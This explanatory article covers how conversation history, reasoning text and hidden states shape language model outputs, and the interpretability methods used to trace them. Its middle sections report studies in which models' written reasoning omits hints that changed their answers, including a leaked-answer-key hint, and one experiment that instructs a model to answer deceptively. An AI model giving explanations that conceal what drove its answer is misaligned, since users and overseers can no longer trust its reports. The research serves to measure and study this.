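# Whether conversation history and intermediate computation, not only the prompt, shape language model outputs

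## What enters a language model and what it computes from it

A language model is a neural network that extends a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The model's output depends on the user's most recent message, the earlier conversation, standing instructions from whoever runs the service, any reasoning the model has already written out, and the numbers the network computes internally from all of this. Researchers have tried to measure how much each of these changes the output, and they disagree about which of them is responsible for the answer when a model reasons at length.

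### The token sequence behind a chat

A user might ask an assistant why the sky is blue, receive four paragraphs on how air scatters light, and then write "Shorter, please".

The model receives those two words together with the rest of the chat, which software first joins into one sequence of tokens, with markers where each turn opens and closes. The sequence consists roughly of the operator's standing instructions in a system turn, then "Why is the sky blue?" in a user turn, then the full text of the earlier four-paragraph reply in an assistant turn, then "Shorter, please" in another user turn. It ends with a marker that opens a new assistant turn, and the model continues from there.

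A chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them. If a developer leaves off the last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The network handles markers as numbers, like every other token. In the input format for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, the marker that begins a message is number 200006 (OpenAI, 2025). Formats differ between models, and some add text that nobody in the chat typed. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* shows the same short customer-service chat in two formats. The format for SmolLM2 adds a sentence giving the model's name and maker, and the one for Llama 3.2 adds a knowledge cutoff and the current date.

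The sequence grows with every turn because the model retains nothing from the previous turn. OpenAI tells developers that each text-generation request is "independent and stateless", so the earlier messages must be included again. A developer can have OpenAI's servers include them by passing an identifier for the previous response, but the old tokens still enter the model, and OpenAI still bills for them as input.

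People use the word "prompt" to mean either the user's latest message or the whole context, which is everything the model receives when it produces the next token, including system instructions, earlier turns, the latest message and the model's own output so far. If "prompt" means the latest message, the claim that the output depends only on the prompt is false, because the same message can produce different outputs when the conversation history (all the turns before it) is different. For example, if the latest message is "Shorter, please", the model will write about a job application only if the history contains something like a draft cover letter. Such messages are common. Tannenbaum (2026) found in *The Prompt Is Not the Query* that the last message omits some earlier part of the request in 45 to 50 per cent of multi-turn chats.

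If "prompt" means the whole context, the claim that the prompt alone shapes the output is nearly true by definition. The network's weights, which are the numbers set in training, and the operator's settings usually stay the same from one request to the next. Only the context and the software's random choice of each token vary.

The context can differ from the conversation on the user's screen. According to *Context windows*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, it includes tool definitions, tool results, documents and images as well as messages. Long chats can also exceed the space available. Anthropic's servers can then replace older turns with a summary, and some chat interfaces drop the oldest turns. A removed turn can affect the reply only through its influence on the summary or on later turns.

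Many recent models write out reasoning before their final answer. This text, which researchers often call chain of thought, is part of the context while the model composes that answer, even if the interface hides it. Whether it stays in the context for the next turn varies. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tells developers to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given its final answer, and to keep it only around calls to outside tools. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes hosted models that also discard reasoning between turns, while newer OpenAI guidance offers a setting that brings it back on models that support it. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning by default on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models and strips it on older ones. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, if a developer switches models mid-conversation and the new model cannot use the old reasoning, it answers without it. Two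 chats that look identical on screen can therefore give the model different contexts.

### How a transformer produces a token

Given a context of t tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The expression is the probability that the next token is xₜ₊₁, given all the tokens from x₁ to xₜ. These include the tokens of the latest message, which have no special place in the formula. The model learns only through training to treat them as the message to answer.

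Nearly all chat models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the steps. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,560 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (34 of them in that model), and each layer adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, layer ℓ performs two additions:

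h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector the network holds for one token after layer ℓ, called a hidden state or activation. Each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it, so researchers describe the running total across layers as a residual stream that every component reads from and writes to.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. For every token, an attention head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position up to and including the current one, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and converts these scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and writes the sum into the current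 position's residual stream. This is how information from the four paragraphs about the sky reaches the end of the sequence, where the only text nearby is "Shorter, please" and a few markers.

After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the last position into one score per vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities. One such run of the network is called a forward pass. A forward pass involves no randomness, so the same weights and context give the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences when hardware adds numbers in a different order.

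Then the software picks a token. It may always take the likeliest one, which engineers call greedy decoding. More often it samples, so that if the model gives "Air" a probability of 0.5 and "Sunlight" 0.3, about half of all replies start with "Air" and three in ten with "Sunlight". The chosen token joins the end of the context and the network runs again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

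Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the sequence after k new tokens, M is the model together with the sampling step, and ⊕ means "append". They treat the random seed, the number from which software generates its random draws, as part of the call to M. With the seed included, the whole process is a fixed function of its inputs.

The loop does not have to recompute everything for every new token, because no position receives anything from the positions after it. The keys and values for "Why is the sky blue?" are the same whether the model has written one word of its reply or a hundred. Inference software therefore stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache and computes new ones only for the newest token. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, calculate that the cache for Gemma 3 4B takes up about 136 kilobytes of memory per token: two vectors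 (key and value) × 34 layers × 4 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes. A chat of 20 turns fills more than 100 megabytes. The network could recompute the cache's contents from the tokens, so the cache is not a memory separate from the text. Qasim and colleagues confirmed this by removing the cache from six models without changing their output.

### Determination and mediation

That the context fixes the probabilities does not settle what happens in between. The keys a person presses on a pocket calculator determine the number on the display, and the circuits still do the sum. A mediator is something through which a cause has its effect, and hidden states are mediators in this sense. A model that reasons before answering has the following structure:

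```
conversation history + latest message
      ├──────────────────────────────────────┐
      ▼                                      ▼
hidden states ───► reasoning text ───► hidden states ───► answer
(reasoning)               ▲            (answering)          ▲
                          │                                 │
                    random draws                      random draws
```

When a language model runs normally, the only inputs to its hidden states are tokens. The context therefore affects the output through the hidden states, which are not an independent influence. It can be true both that the answer depends only on the context and that hidden states produce the answer.

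Reasoning text also comes between the user's message and the answer, but the model samples its tokens, so the text depends on random draws as well as on the original context. Once the model has generated a token, every later forward pass takes it as input.

An example with invented probabilities shows the difference. A user asks whether 221 is prime, and the right answer is "no" because 221 = 13 × 17. Suppose the model's reasoning text includes a test of 13 as a divisor with probability 0.7 and stops before that test with probability 0.3. The model then answers "no" with probability 0.9 if the text includes the test and 0.2 if it stops early. Before the model writes any reasoning, the chance of the right answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The context determines that figure, but the reasoning text can vary between runs, and once the model has written the text that stops early, the chance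 is 0.2.

Now let the user have remarked earlier in the chat that 221 looks prime to them. Suppose the remark changes the numbers as follows.

| | Reasoning tries 13 | "No" if it tries 13 | "No" if it stops early | "No" overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the remark | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| With the remark | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.44 |

The remark lowers the chance of a correct answer by 0.25 through two paths. It makes the useful line of reasoning rarer, and it affects the answer directly, because the model attends to the remark as well as the reasoning text when it answers. If the remark changed only how often the useful reasoning appears (the first column), the chance of a correct answer would be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. The reasoning text would then account for 0.21 of the drop and the direct path for 0.04. Changing the chance of a correct answer given the reasoning (the second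 column) first gives 0.18 and 0.07. The split differs because the effect of each path depends on the state of the other, so any single figure for how much of the effect goes through the reasoning depends on the method chosen. Both paths run through hidden states, as any influence of the context must.

### How researchers trace the route

The most direct experiment is a text intervention, in which a researcher edits, deletes or inserts tokens in the history or the reasoning text, runs the model again and compares the answers. In the example, pasting reasoning from a chat without the remark into a chat with it would isolate the direct path. A change in the answer shows that the text made a difference but not how, because new text also produces new hidden states and often changes the number of tokens, and so the amount of computation. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of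 Thought*, therefore asks for experiments that change the meaning of a reasoning step while holding the amount of computation fixed. Anthropic's interface cryptographically signs Claude's reasoning and returns an error if anyone modifies it, so outsiders who want to edit reasoning freely need a model they can run themselves.

Other methods work on the hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from them, such as whether a statement is true. The simplest kind computes its prediction as a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probing as a measure of "information availability in a representation, not causal use". Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe can mislead. It may detect something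 that is only correlated with the property in question, later layers may not use the information it reads, and a complicated probe can fit noise. To check for this last problem, researchers train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a probe reads from a model are the ones the model uses. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. Using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a hidden state into thousands of separate features, they ranked features by how heavily an existing truth probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. Deleting features from both lists flipped the answer on up to 27 per cent of statements, while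 deleting features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6 per cent and deleting random ones flipped 1 per cent. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the contrast shrank to 12 per cent against 8.5. The direction of the result is therefore better supported than its size, and it comes from a single model and task.

Other networks show the same mismatch. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that probes could read many facts about Sudoku grids and mazes from a puzzle-solving network's internal states, yet removing the directions the probes used had about as little effect as removing random ones. Probes can also miss information in states that affect the output. In the image models of *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), swapping some internal states changed the model's count of objects, although probes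 could recover hardly any information about the count from those states.

This kind of swapping is called activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies hidden states from one run into the other at a chosen layer and position, and lets the forward pass continue. The experiment is informative because the patched hidden states no longer follow from the context. If the answer shifts towards the one from the run that supplied the states, those states carried something the model uses. If the answer does not change, the result is less conclusive, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere or the researcher may have picked the wrong place. A positive result also does not identify what the copied state contains, since a hidden state holds many things at once. Researchers therefore often combine patching with a probe and copy only the part of the state that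 the probe reads.

In steering, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the hidden states to push the model towards a behaviour, such as refusing a request. Success shows that this direction is enough to produce the behaviour, but not whether the model relies on it without the intervention. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, which a model may also represent in several other ways. Steering can also have unintended effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) questions how effective and selective such interventions are. It also warns that being able to read a coming story event from the hidden states with a probe does not prove that the model is planning the event, because the same information may help with the current word.

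These methods bear on a dispute about how models reason at length, in which Wang distinguishes three positions. The first is that the reasoning takes place in the written text, and hidden states serve to produce and process each step. The second is that it takes place in the sequence of hidden states, and the text is a partial and sometimes inaccurate report of it. The third attributes the reasoning to the extra computation that additional tokens allow, regardless of their content.

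## The view that the written text carries the reasoning

The claim that a model's reasoning takes place in its written text can mean two things. Suppose a model writes "221 ÷ 13 = 17" and then answers that 221 is not prime. In the first version, the line helps because the model uses it as a person would, as a statement that 13 divides 221. In the second, the line helps because its tokens are inputs to every later forward pass, and the network may use them quite differently from a person. Evidence that the tokens matter supports both versions, so it can't show whether the model relies on what the line means to a person.

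### Tokens as the state of a computation

Levy and colleagues defend the second version under the name State over Tokens. They start from the generation loop

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

in which S₀ is the user's input. Their first premise is that a single call to the model M can do only a limited amount of work, because the network has a fixed number of layers. A longer input raises the limit slightly, by an amount that does not depend on what the tokens are.

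The second premise is that only the sequence passes from one call to the next, since a KV cache holds only what the network could recompute from the tokens. Sₖ therefore determines what the next call can compute. A model can solve a problem too large for one call only if earlier calls add something useful to the sequence.

The third premise is that a token's effect on the next call depends only on M. The trained weights determine each token's role, which may differ from the meaning an English speaker would give it.

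In computer science, "state" is information that captures where a process stands and helps determine what it does next. Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning tokens are state in this sense. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, similarly compares the loop in which a model generates text and reads it back to a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own hidden state back in at each step. In this comparison, the text serves as the hidden state.

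Levy and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person in a room, trying to solve a problem written on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they came in. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word. They need the board to solve the problem, but an onlooker can still misread it, because the person might do several sums in their head and write only the result, or use private shorthand. For example, the person might write "CHECK" to mark where to resume, and the onlooker might take it to mean "check the previous step".

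In a shorter account for general readers, Levy and colleagues add that to match a transformer, the person would have to re-read the board from the beginning in every interval and try to predict each word, which reconstructs the mental work behind it. This matters because attention also draws on earlier positions, so intermediate work that never reached the board is still available later, provided the network can redo it from the tokens.

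### The Catalan numbers

A simpler process makes the gap between state and explanation easier to see. The Catalan numbers, which turn up in many counting problems, begin with C₀ = 1 and continue by the rule

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

Let M now be a small function that takes a request for the sixth Catalan number, together with the numbers so far, and appends the next one:

```
S₀ = 6th?
S₁ = 6th?, 1
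S₂ = 6th?, 1, 1
S₃ = 6th?, 1, 1, 2
S₄ = 6th?, 1, 1, 2, 5
S₅ = 6th?, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14
S₆ = 6th?, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42
```

In the last call, the function computes 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. This calculation uses every earlier number, but the sequence doesn't include the products, so a reader who saw only the six numbers could guess the rule without being sure of it. The sequence can also leave out results. A function that computed two numbers per call and wrote down only the second would produce 1, 5, 42.

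Levy and colleagues then change the encoding so that the function subtracts 10 from each number it receives, applies the rule, and adds 10 before writing the result. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, then subtracts 10 from the last number and returns 42. A reader who applied the Catalan rule directly to the written numbers would expect 1,002 after 24. The function still depends on the written numbers. If someone changed the 15 to 16, it would go on to write 26 and 58, and would return 48.

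Text can therefore be necessary for an answer without explaining it. Levy and colleagues extend the point to ordinary sentences. When a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the words may reflect a real check or serve some other function in the later computation.

The example shows only that such an encoding is possible. Someone designed the function that adds 10, whereas a language model would have to learn its code. Its training on ordinary English may favour using words in their ordinary senses. Levy and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open. They also cite studies in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still answered correctly. Either a private code or extra computation alone would explain that result.

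Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a reader can tell from the wording which reasoning steps matter. They measured a step's importance by how much it changes the probability that the model ends at its original answer, estimating that probability from 50 fresh continuations at each step. In one geometry solution, two steps began "Alternatively, maybe" and raised the possibility of a mistake. One had no effect, while the other uncovered a sign error in the placement of a point and increased the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent.

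When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps, the best model scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allows. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10 to 20 per cent on solutions with right ones. These low scores are weaker evidence for a private code than they seem, because the measure gives a step no importance if the model would have reached the same answer without it, even by writing an equivalent step. A judge can understand a step perfectly and still misjudge its importance because it doesn't know what the model would otherwise have written.

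### Tasks in which the answer must pass through the text

The case that written steps carry their ordinary meaning is strongest where engineers build a system so that the answer has to come from those steps. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates a question into a program with English comments, and a conventional interpreter runs the program. Given a car park with 3 cars and 2 more arriving, the model writes out the subquestions with Python code for each, and the interpreter returns 5. A private code would fail here, because the interpreter follows the fixed rules of Python. The method also beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten benchmarks, with the largest relative gain, 21.4 per cent, on working out family relationships from short stories. Similarly, in *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model writes a formal statement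 of a logic problem and a deterministic solver derives the answer.

The guarantee covers only the step from program to answer. Lyu and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not claim the translation stage is interpretable. When the question is whether a pear would sink in water, the language model supplies the pear's density and the solver does the comparison. A misleading remark in the question could change that density without appearing anywhere in the program. In the main experiments, nothing forces the program's English comments to agree with its code either.

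Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, kept the reasoning steps in English. Their model, built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, split a question into subquestions and answered each in a fresh context that did not contain the original question. It then answered the original question with the subanswers in its context. When the researchers added biasing features, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 11.3 points with ordinary chain of thought and by 3.6 with separate contexts. When the model wrote its subquestions and subanswers in a single context, accuracy fell by 16 points. The protection therefore came from separating the contexts rather than from the question-and-answer format. On unbiased questions, however, accuracy was lower with separate contexts, at 81.8 per cent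 against 86 for ordinary chain of thought.

Written plans for using tools can also carry the reasoning. Wang set up HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require several facts, so that success depended on a written plan for what to retrieve. With equal resources, methods that operated through the text beat the best alternative by 2.3 accuracy points, and they did better on all three models he tested. Hidden states also mattered, since disabling the ones he had identified as carrying intermediate results lowered accuracy by 5 points more than a comparable sham intervention did.

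An ordinary chat has none of these constraints, so the answer can draw directly on the question and the history. On a hard problem, the model may still have to rely on its written steps, because one forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review, cites work in which answers depended more on the reasoning text when problems required more computation and when developers had tuned the model for reasoning. Larger models without that tuning tended to answer without relying on their reasoning text.

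### Hints that the reasoning text leaves out

Researchers test for such bypassing by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to a wrong option. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that option. If the reasoning text does not mention the hint, they count the text as unfaithful, meaning that it omits what produced the answer.

According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They gave models worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern, or attributed a suggested answer to an authority. These cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more often than other models. The rates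 could still be low. Young reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, a written hint changed the model's answer to the one the hint suggested. Young used two automatic classifiers to check whether the reasoning text acknowledged the hint. One was Claude Sonnet 4, and the other combined keyword rules with a panel of three language models.

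| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, per Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, per keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Question metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
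| Someone obtained the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Across all hints, the two classifiers gave acknowledgement rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, rates ranged from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader criterion for acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. The percentages depend so much on the wording and the judge that they are a poor guide to how often a given model's reasoning omits an influence on its answer in normal use. Some reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may also be accurate, because Young compared one run without the hint to one run with it, and a few answers may have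 changed for other reasons.

Even so, both classifiers found that every model sometimes failed to acknowledge the hints. In Claude Sonnet 4's classifications, the models most often failed to acknowledge the claim about a previous conversation, which resembles real conversation history more than the other hints do. Users who see only the final answer learn even less, since a rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of final answers.

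Other work shows that the reasoning text may change little when the answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning texts a model produced when it gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. With the closing attribution removed, these texts were 96 per cent as similar to each other as texts that led to the same answer. GPT-4o was an exception, as its reasoning changed along with its answer. Highly similar texts can still differ decisively, since adding "not" to one sentence can reverse a conclusion.

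Planted hints also test only one known influence at a time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points to cases without a hint, in which a model may answer "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

### Whether silence about a hint means the steps were idle

A hint can work by changing which arguments the model writes down. If a professor's opinion leads the model to list only the points in favour of option B, those points may produce the answer even though the text never mentions the professor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue on this ground in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that many supposedly unfaithful texts are merely incomplete.

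To test this they separated the two paths. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model writes for it, let xₕ be the question with the hint and cₕ the reasoning that follows from it, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change from adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect is the change from swapping in the reasoning that the hint produced while leaving the hint out of the question. The two effects need not add up to the total. In the invented example about 221, the direct effect is a fall of 0.07 and the indirect effect a fall of 0.21, which sum to 0.28, but the total fall is 0.25.

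Zaman and Srivastava applied this to reasoning texts that did not mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect generally dominated when metadata gave away the answer, but more of the effect went through the reasoning when black squares marked the suggested option. In Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the text that followed a metadata hint lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

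The language model Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint had a precision of only 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent, so some texts counted as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it. They repeated two other faithfulness tests on texts with no hint words and reached the same conclusions. This makes the weakness less serious, but it could still affect the mediation results.

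Their second argument is less convincing. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one sample mentioned the hint rose to nearly 90 per cent when they drew 16 samples per question from Gemma 3 4B. They take this rise as a sign that texts that don't mention the hint are incomplete reports of reasoning that used it. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13 per cent of samples would also reach 89 per cent at 16 samples, so the rise doesn't show what produced the answers in the samples that didn't mention the hint.

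Du and colleagues' results seem to support the view that the written steps do not affect the answer. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which readers had largely agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. The model gave the suggested answer in 95 per cent of cases with the cue, compared with 37 per cent without it. The cue also reduced the share of responses with at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer, from 58 to 15 per cent, and the answer was usually predictable from the start. The steps may have had no effect, or the model may have been so certain to write steps favouring that answer that no single step changed its probability.

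A researcher can also put the cue in the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting fragments instructing the model to omit an expected item from its answer, for example to omit Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. According to the title, the inserted text influenced the output and the models did not disclose it, so text can direct an answer even when the model explains that answer poorly.

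Direct effects are a problem for the first version of the view because they show that the answer does not depend only on the meaning of the written steps. State over Tokens can accommodate them, since Sₖ includes the hint's tokens as well as the reasoning. It is easy to reconcile with the hint experiments because it only identifies the information that each forward pass receives. Levy and colleagues allow that most of the computation in a pass may never appear in the text.

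## The view that hidden states do the reasoning

If most of the computation in a forward pass never appears in the text, the reasoning may take place in the hidden states, and the text may show only part of it. Wang defends this view in an April 2026 position paper, as a default assumption that allows exceptions.

### Wang's three hypotheses

Wang separates three things that usually change together when a model writes out its reasoning. S is the meaning of the written text. Z is the path of hidden states that carry intermediate results and commitments towards an answer. B is the amount of serial computation, whether the model uses it for longer text, repeated attempts or a search through alternatives. Asking a model to think step by step changes all three, so a higher score doesn't show which of them helped.

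Z includes only hidden states that carry something the task needs, so it leaves out most of what happens in the network. The content these states carry may be spread over many layers and positions, and it may not correspond to any words. Without this restriction the view would be trivial, because every language model output comes from hidden states.

| Hypothesis | What mainly carries the reasoning | Prediction |
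|---|---|---|
| H1 | Hidden states (Z) | Commitment to an answer often forms before the text expresses it, or without any text. Changing the relevant states changes the answer even when the text is incomplete or misleading. |
| H2 | Written text (S) | Changing the text has the strongest effect, and commitment closely follows the written steps. |
| H0 | Serial computation (B) | The same amount of computation in another form produces most of the same gain. |

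Wang favours H1 because he thinks each rival leaves something unexplained. H2 does not easily account for reasoning text that omits what influenced the answer. H0 explains why more computation helps, but not why particular hidden states predict the answer or why altering them changes it. He adds that H0 risks explaining nothing, since almost any improvement can be attributed afterwards to more computation. His evidence for H1 comes from probes that read the answer early, interventions on hidden states, and models that reason without words. He gives interventions more weight than probes, and the most weight to interventions that hold the amount of computation fixed.

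The argument from omissions is the weakest of these. An incomplete text counts against H2 but doesn't favour H1 over H0. Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis also showed that a text can transmit a hint's effect without mentioning the hint.

Wang would stop treating H1 as the default if well-controlled experiments repeatedly found that editing the text changes answers more than comparable edits to hidden states, or that extra computation alone produces the gains now credited to hidden states. He proposes an experiment with six conditions: an unmodified run, a change to the meaning of the text, a control text of similar length without that meaning, a change to chosen hidden states, a sham change to hidden states, and extra computation with no other change. He says researchers should also measure when the model commits to its answer, and decide in advance which results would support which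 hypothesis.

He ran a version of this on three open models. On GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected set of school maths word problems, methods that acted on hidden states were 1.9 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative using the same amount of computation. Disabling the states he had identified as carrying intermediate results lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than a sham intervention did, and copying correct states into failing runs raised it by 6.3 points more than copying random ones. He compared H1 with H2 most directly by corrupting the text while preserving those states, and then doing the reverse. Accuracy was 4.9 points higher when he preserved the states. On HotpotQA, where success depended on a written plan, it was 1.9 points higher when he preserved the text. Extra computation worked best on harder maths problems, by 3.4 points, and no approach was clearly best on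 programming.

The winners match his predictions, but he also created some of the conditions that favoured them. He made the written plan necessary on HotpotQA, and he supplied search and answer-checking on the harder maths problems. GSM8K-Platinum was the only one of the four public benchmarks without such an addition. His evidence for H1 in ordinary reasoning therefore comes from school arithmetic and from problems he generated himself, which covered arithmetic, paths through graphs, planning and the behaviour of code.

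### Two-step recall in a single forward pass

The clearest examples of unwritten reasoning come from questions that need an intermediate fact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed them with "Austin". The model might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, as a person would, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

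To find out, they trained a substitute network that imitates the model's MLP layers using 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They used it to trace which features led to "Austin" and found a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, alongside a more direct route. They then tested the path in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that prepare the model to name a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened those that prepare the model to name a capital but hardly affected the Texas features. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce.

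In July 2026 Anthropic published a larger set of such swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a hidden state disposes the model to say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a small change in the hidden state alters the final-layer states at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This gives a matrix Jₗ, and the lens reads a hidden state h as

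lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗh))

where W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its last hidden state into word scores, norm is a rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Each word thereby gets its own direction at each layer. To swap two concepts, the researchers exchange the hidden state's components along the two directions and leave the rest alone.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the stack of layers than swaps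 of the answer itself. This suggests that the model uses the concept to compute the answer, and that the swaps did not work only because the "ant" direction contained some of the answer "6".

A concept can also be readable in the lens without being used for the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the researchers asked it to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language it named and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. The "Spanish" state therefore meets Wang's definition of Z for naming and inference, but not for continuing the text.

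Recall without written steps is unreliable, however. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question asking directly for a year. At 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, no model reliably beat the one-in-three score expected from guessing, though standard transformers reached about 50 per cent when no background text surrounded the facts. Larger models with more training may do better. These results don't conflict with the Dallas and spider results, because the model had learned those facts in training, whereas the birth years were in the context.

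Part of the difficulty is that layers run in a fixed order. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which a model retrieved the intermediate fact but its later layers often failed to use it. *Opening the Black Box* describes work by Biran and colleagues (2024), who found that in many failures the model identified the intermediate fact too late. They corrected some of the answers by feeding the later layer's state back into an earlier layer so that the computation could run again. The survey also warns that a model can answer some questions through a memorised direct association. In one study, accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three once researchers excluded such questions.

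Writing a step down removes the problem of depth, because the next forward pass starts from the first layer. The July 2026 experiments fit this explanation. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a wide band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say, and accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Accuracy on GSM8K, the original version of the maths set, fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Written steps apparently replace some of what the hidden states would otherwise hold. Evidence from a single forward pass can't settle the dispute over long reasoning, because no new text can enter during the pass and all the reasoning must happen in the hidden states.

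### Planning a rhyme

Planning is a harder case for H2, because an unwritten choice affects text that the model produces several forward passes later. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected a new rhyme word at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with that word in 70 per cent of cases. They varied the position of the intervention in one poem, where it worked only at the line break.

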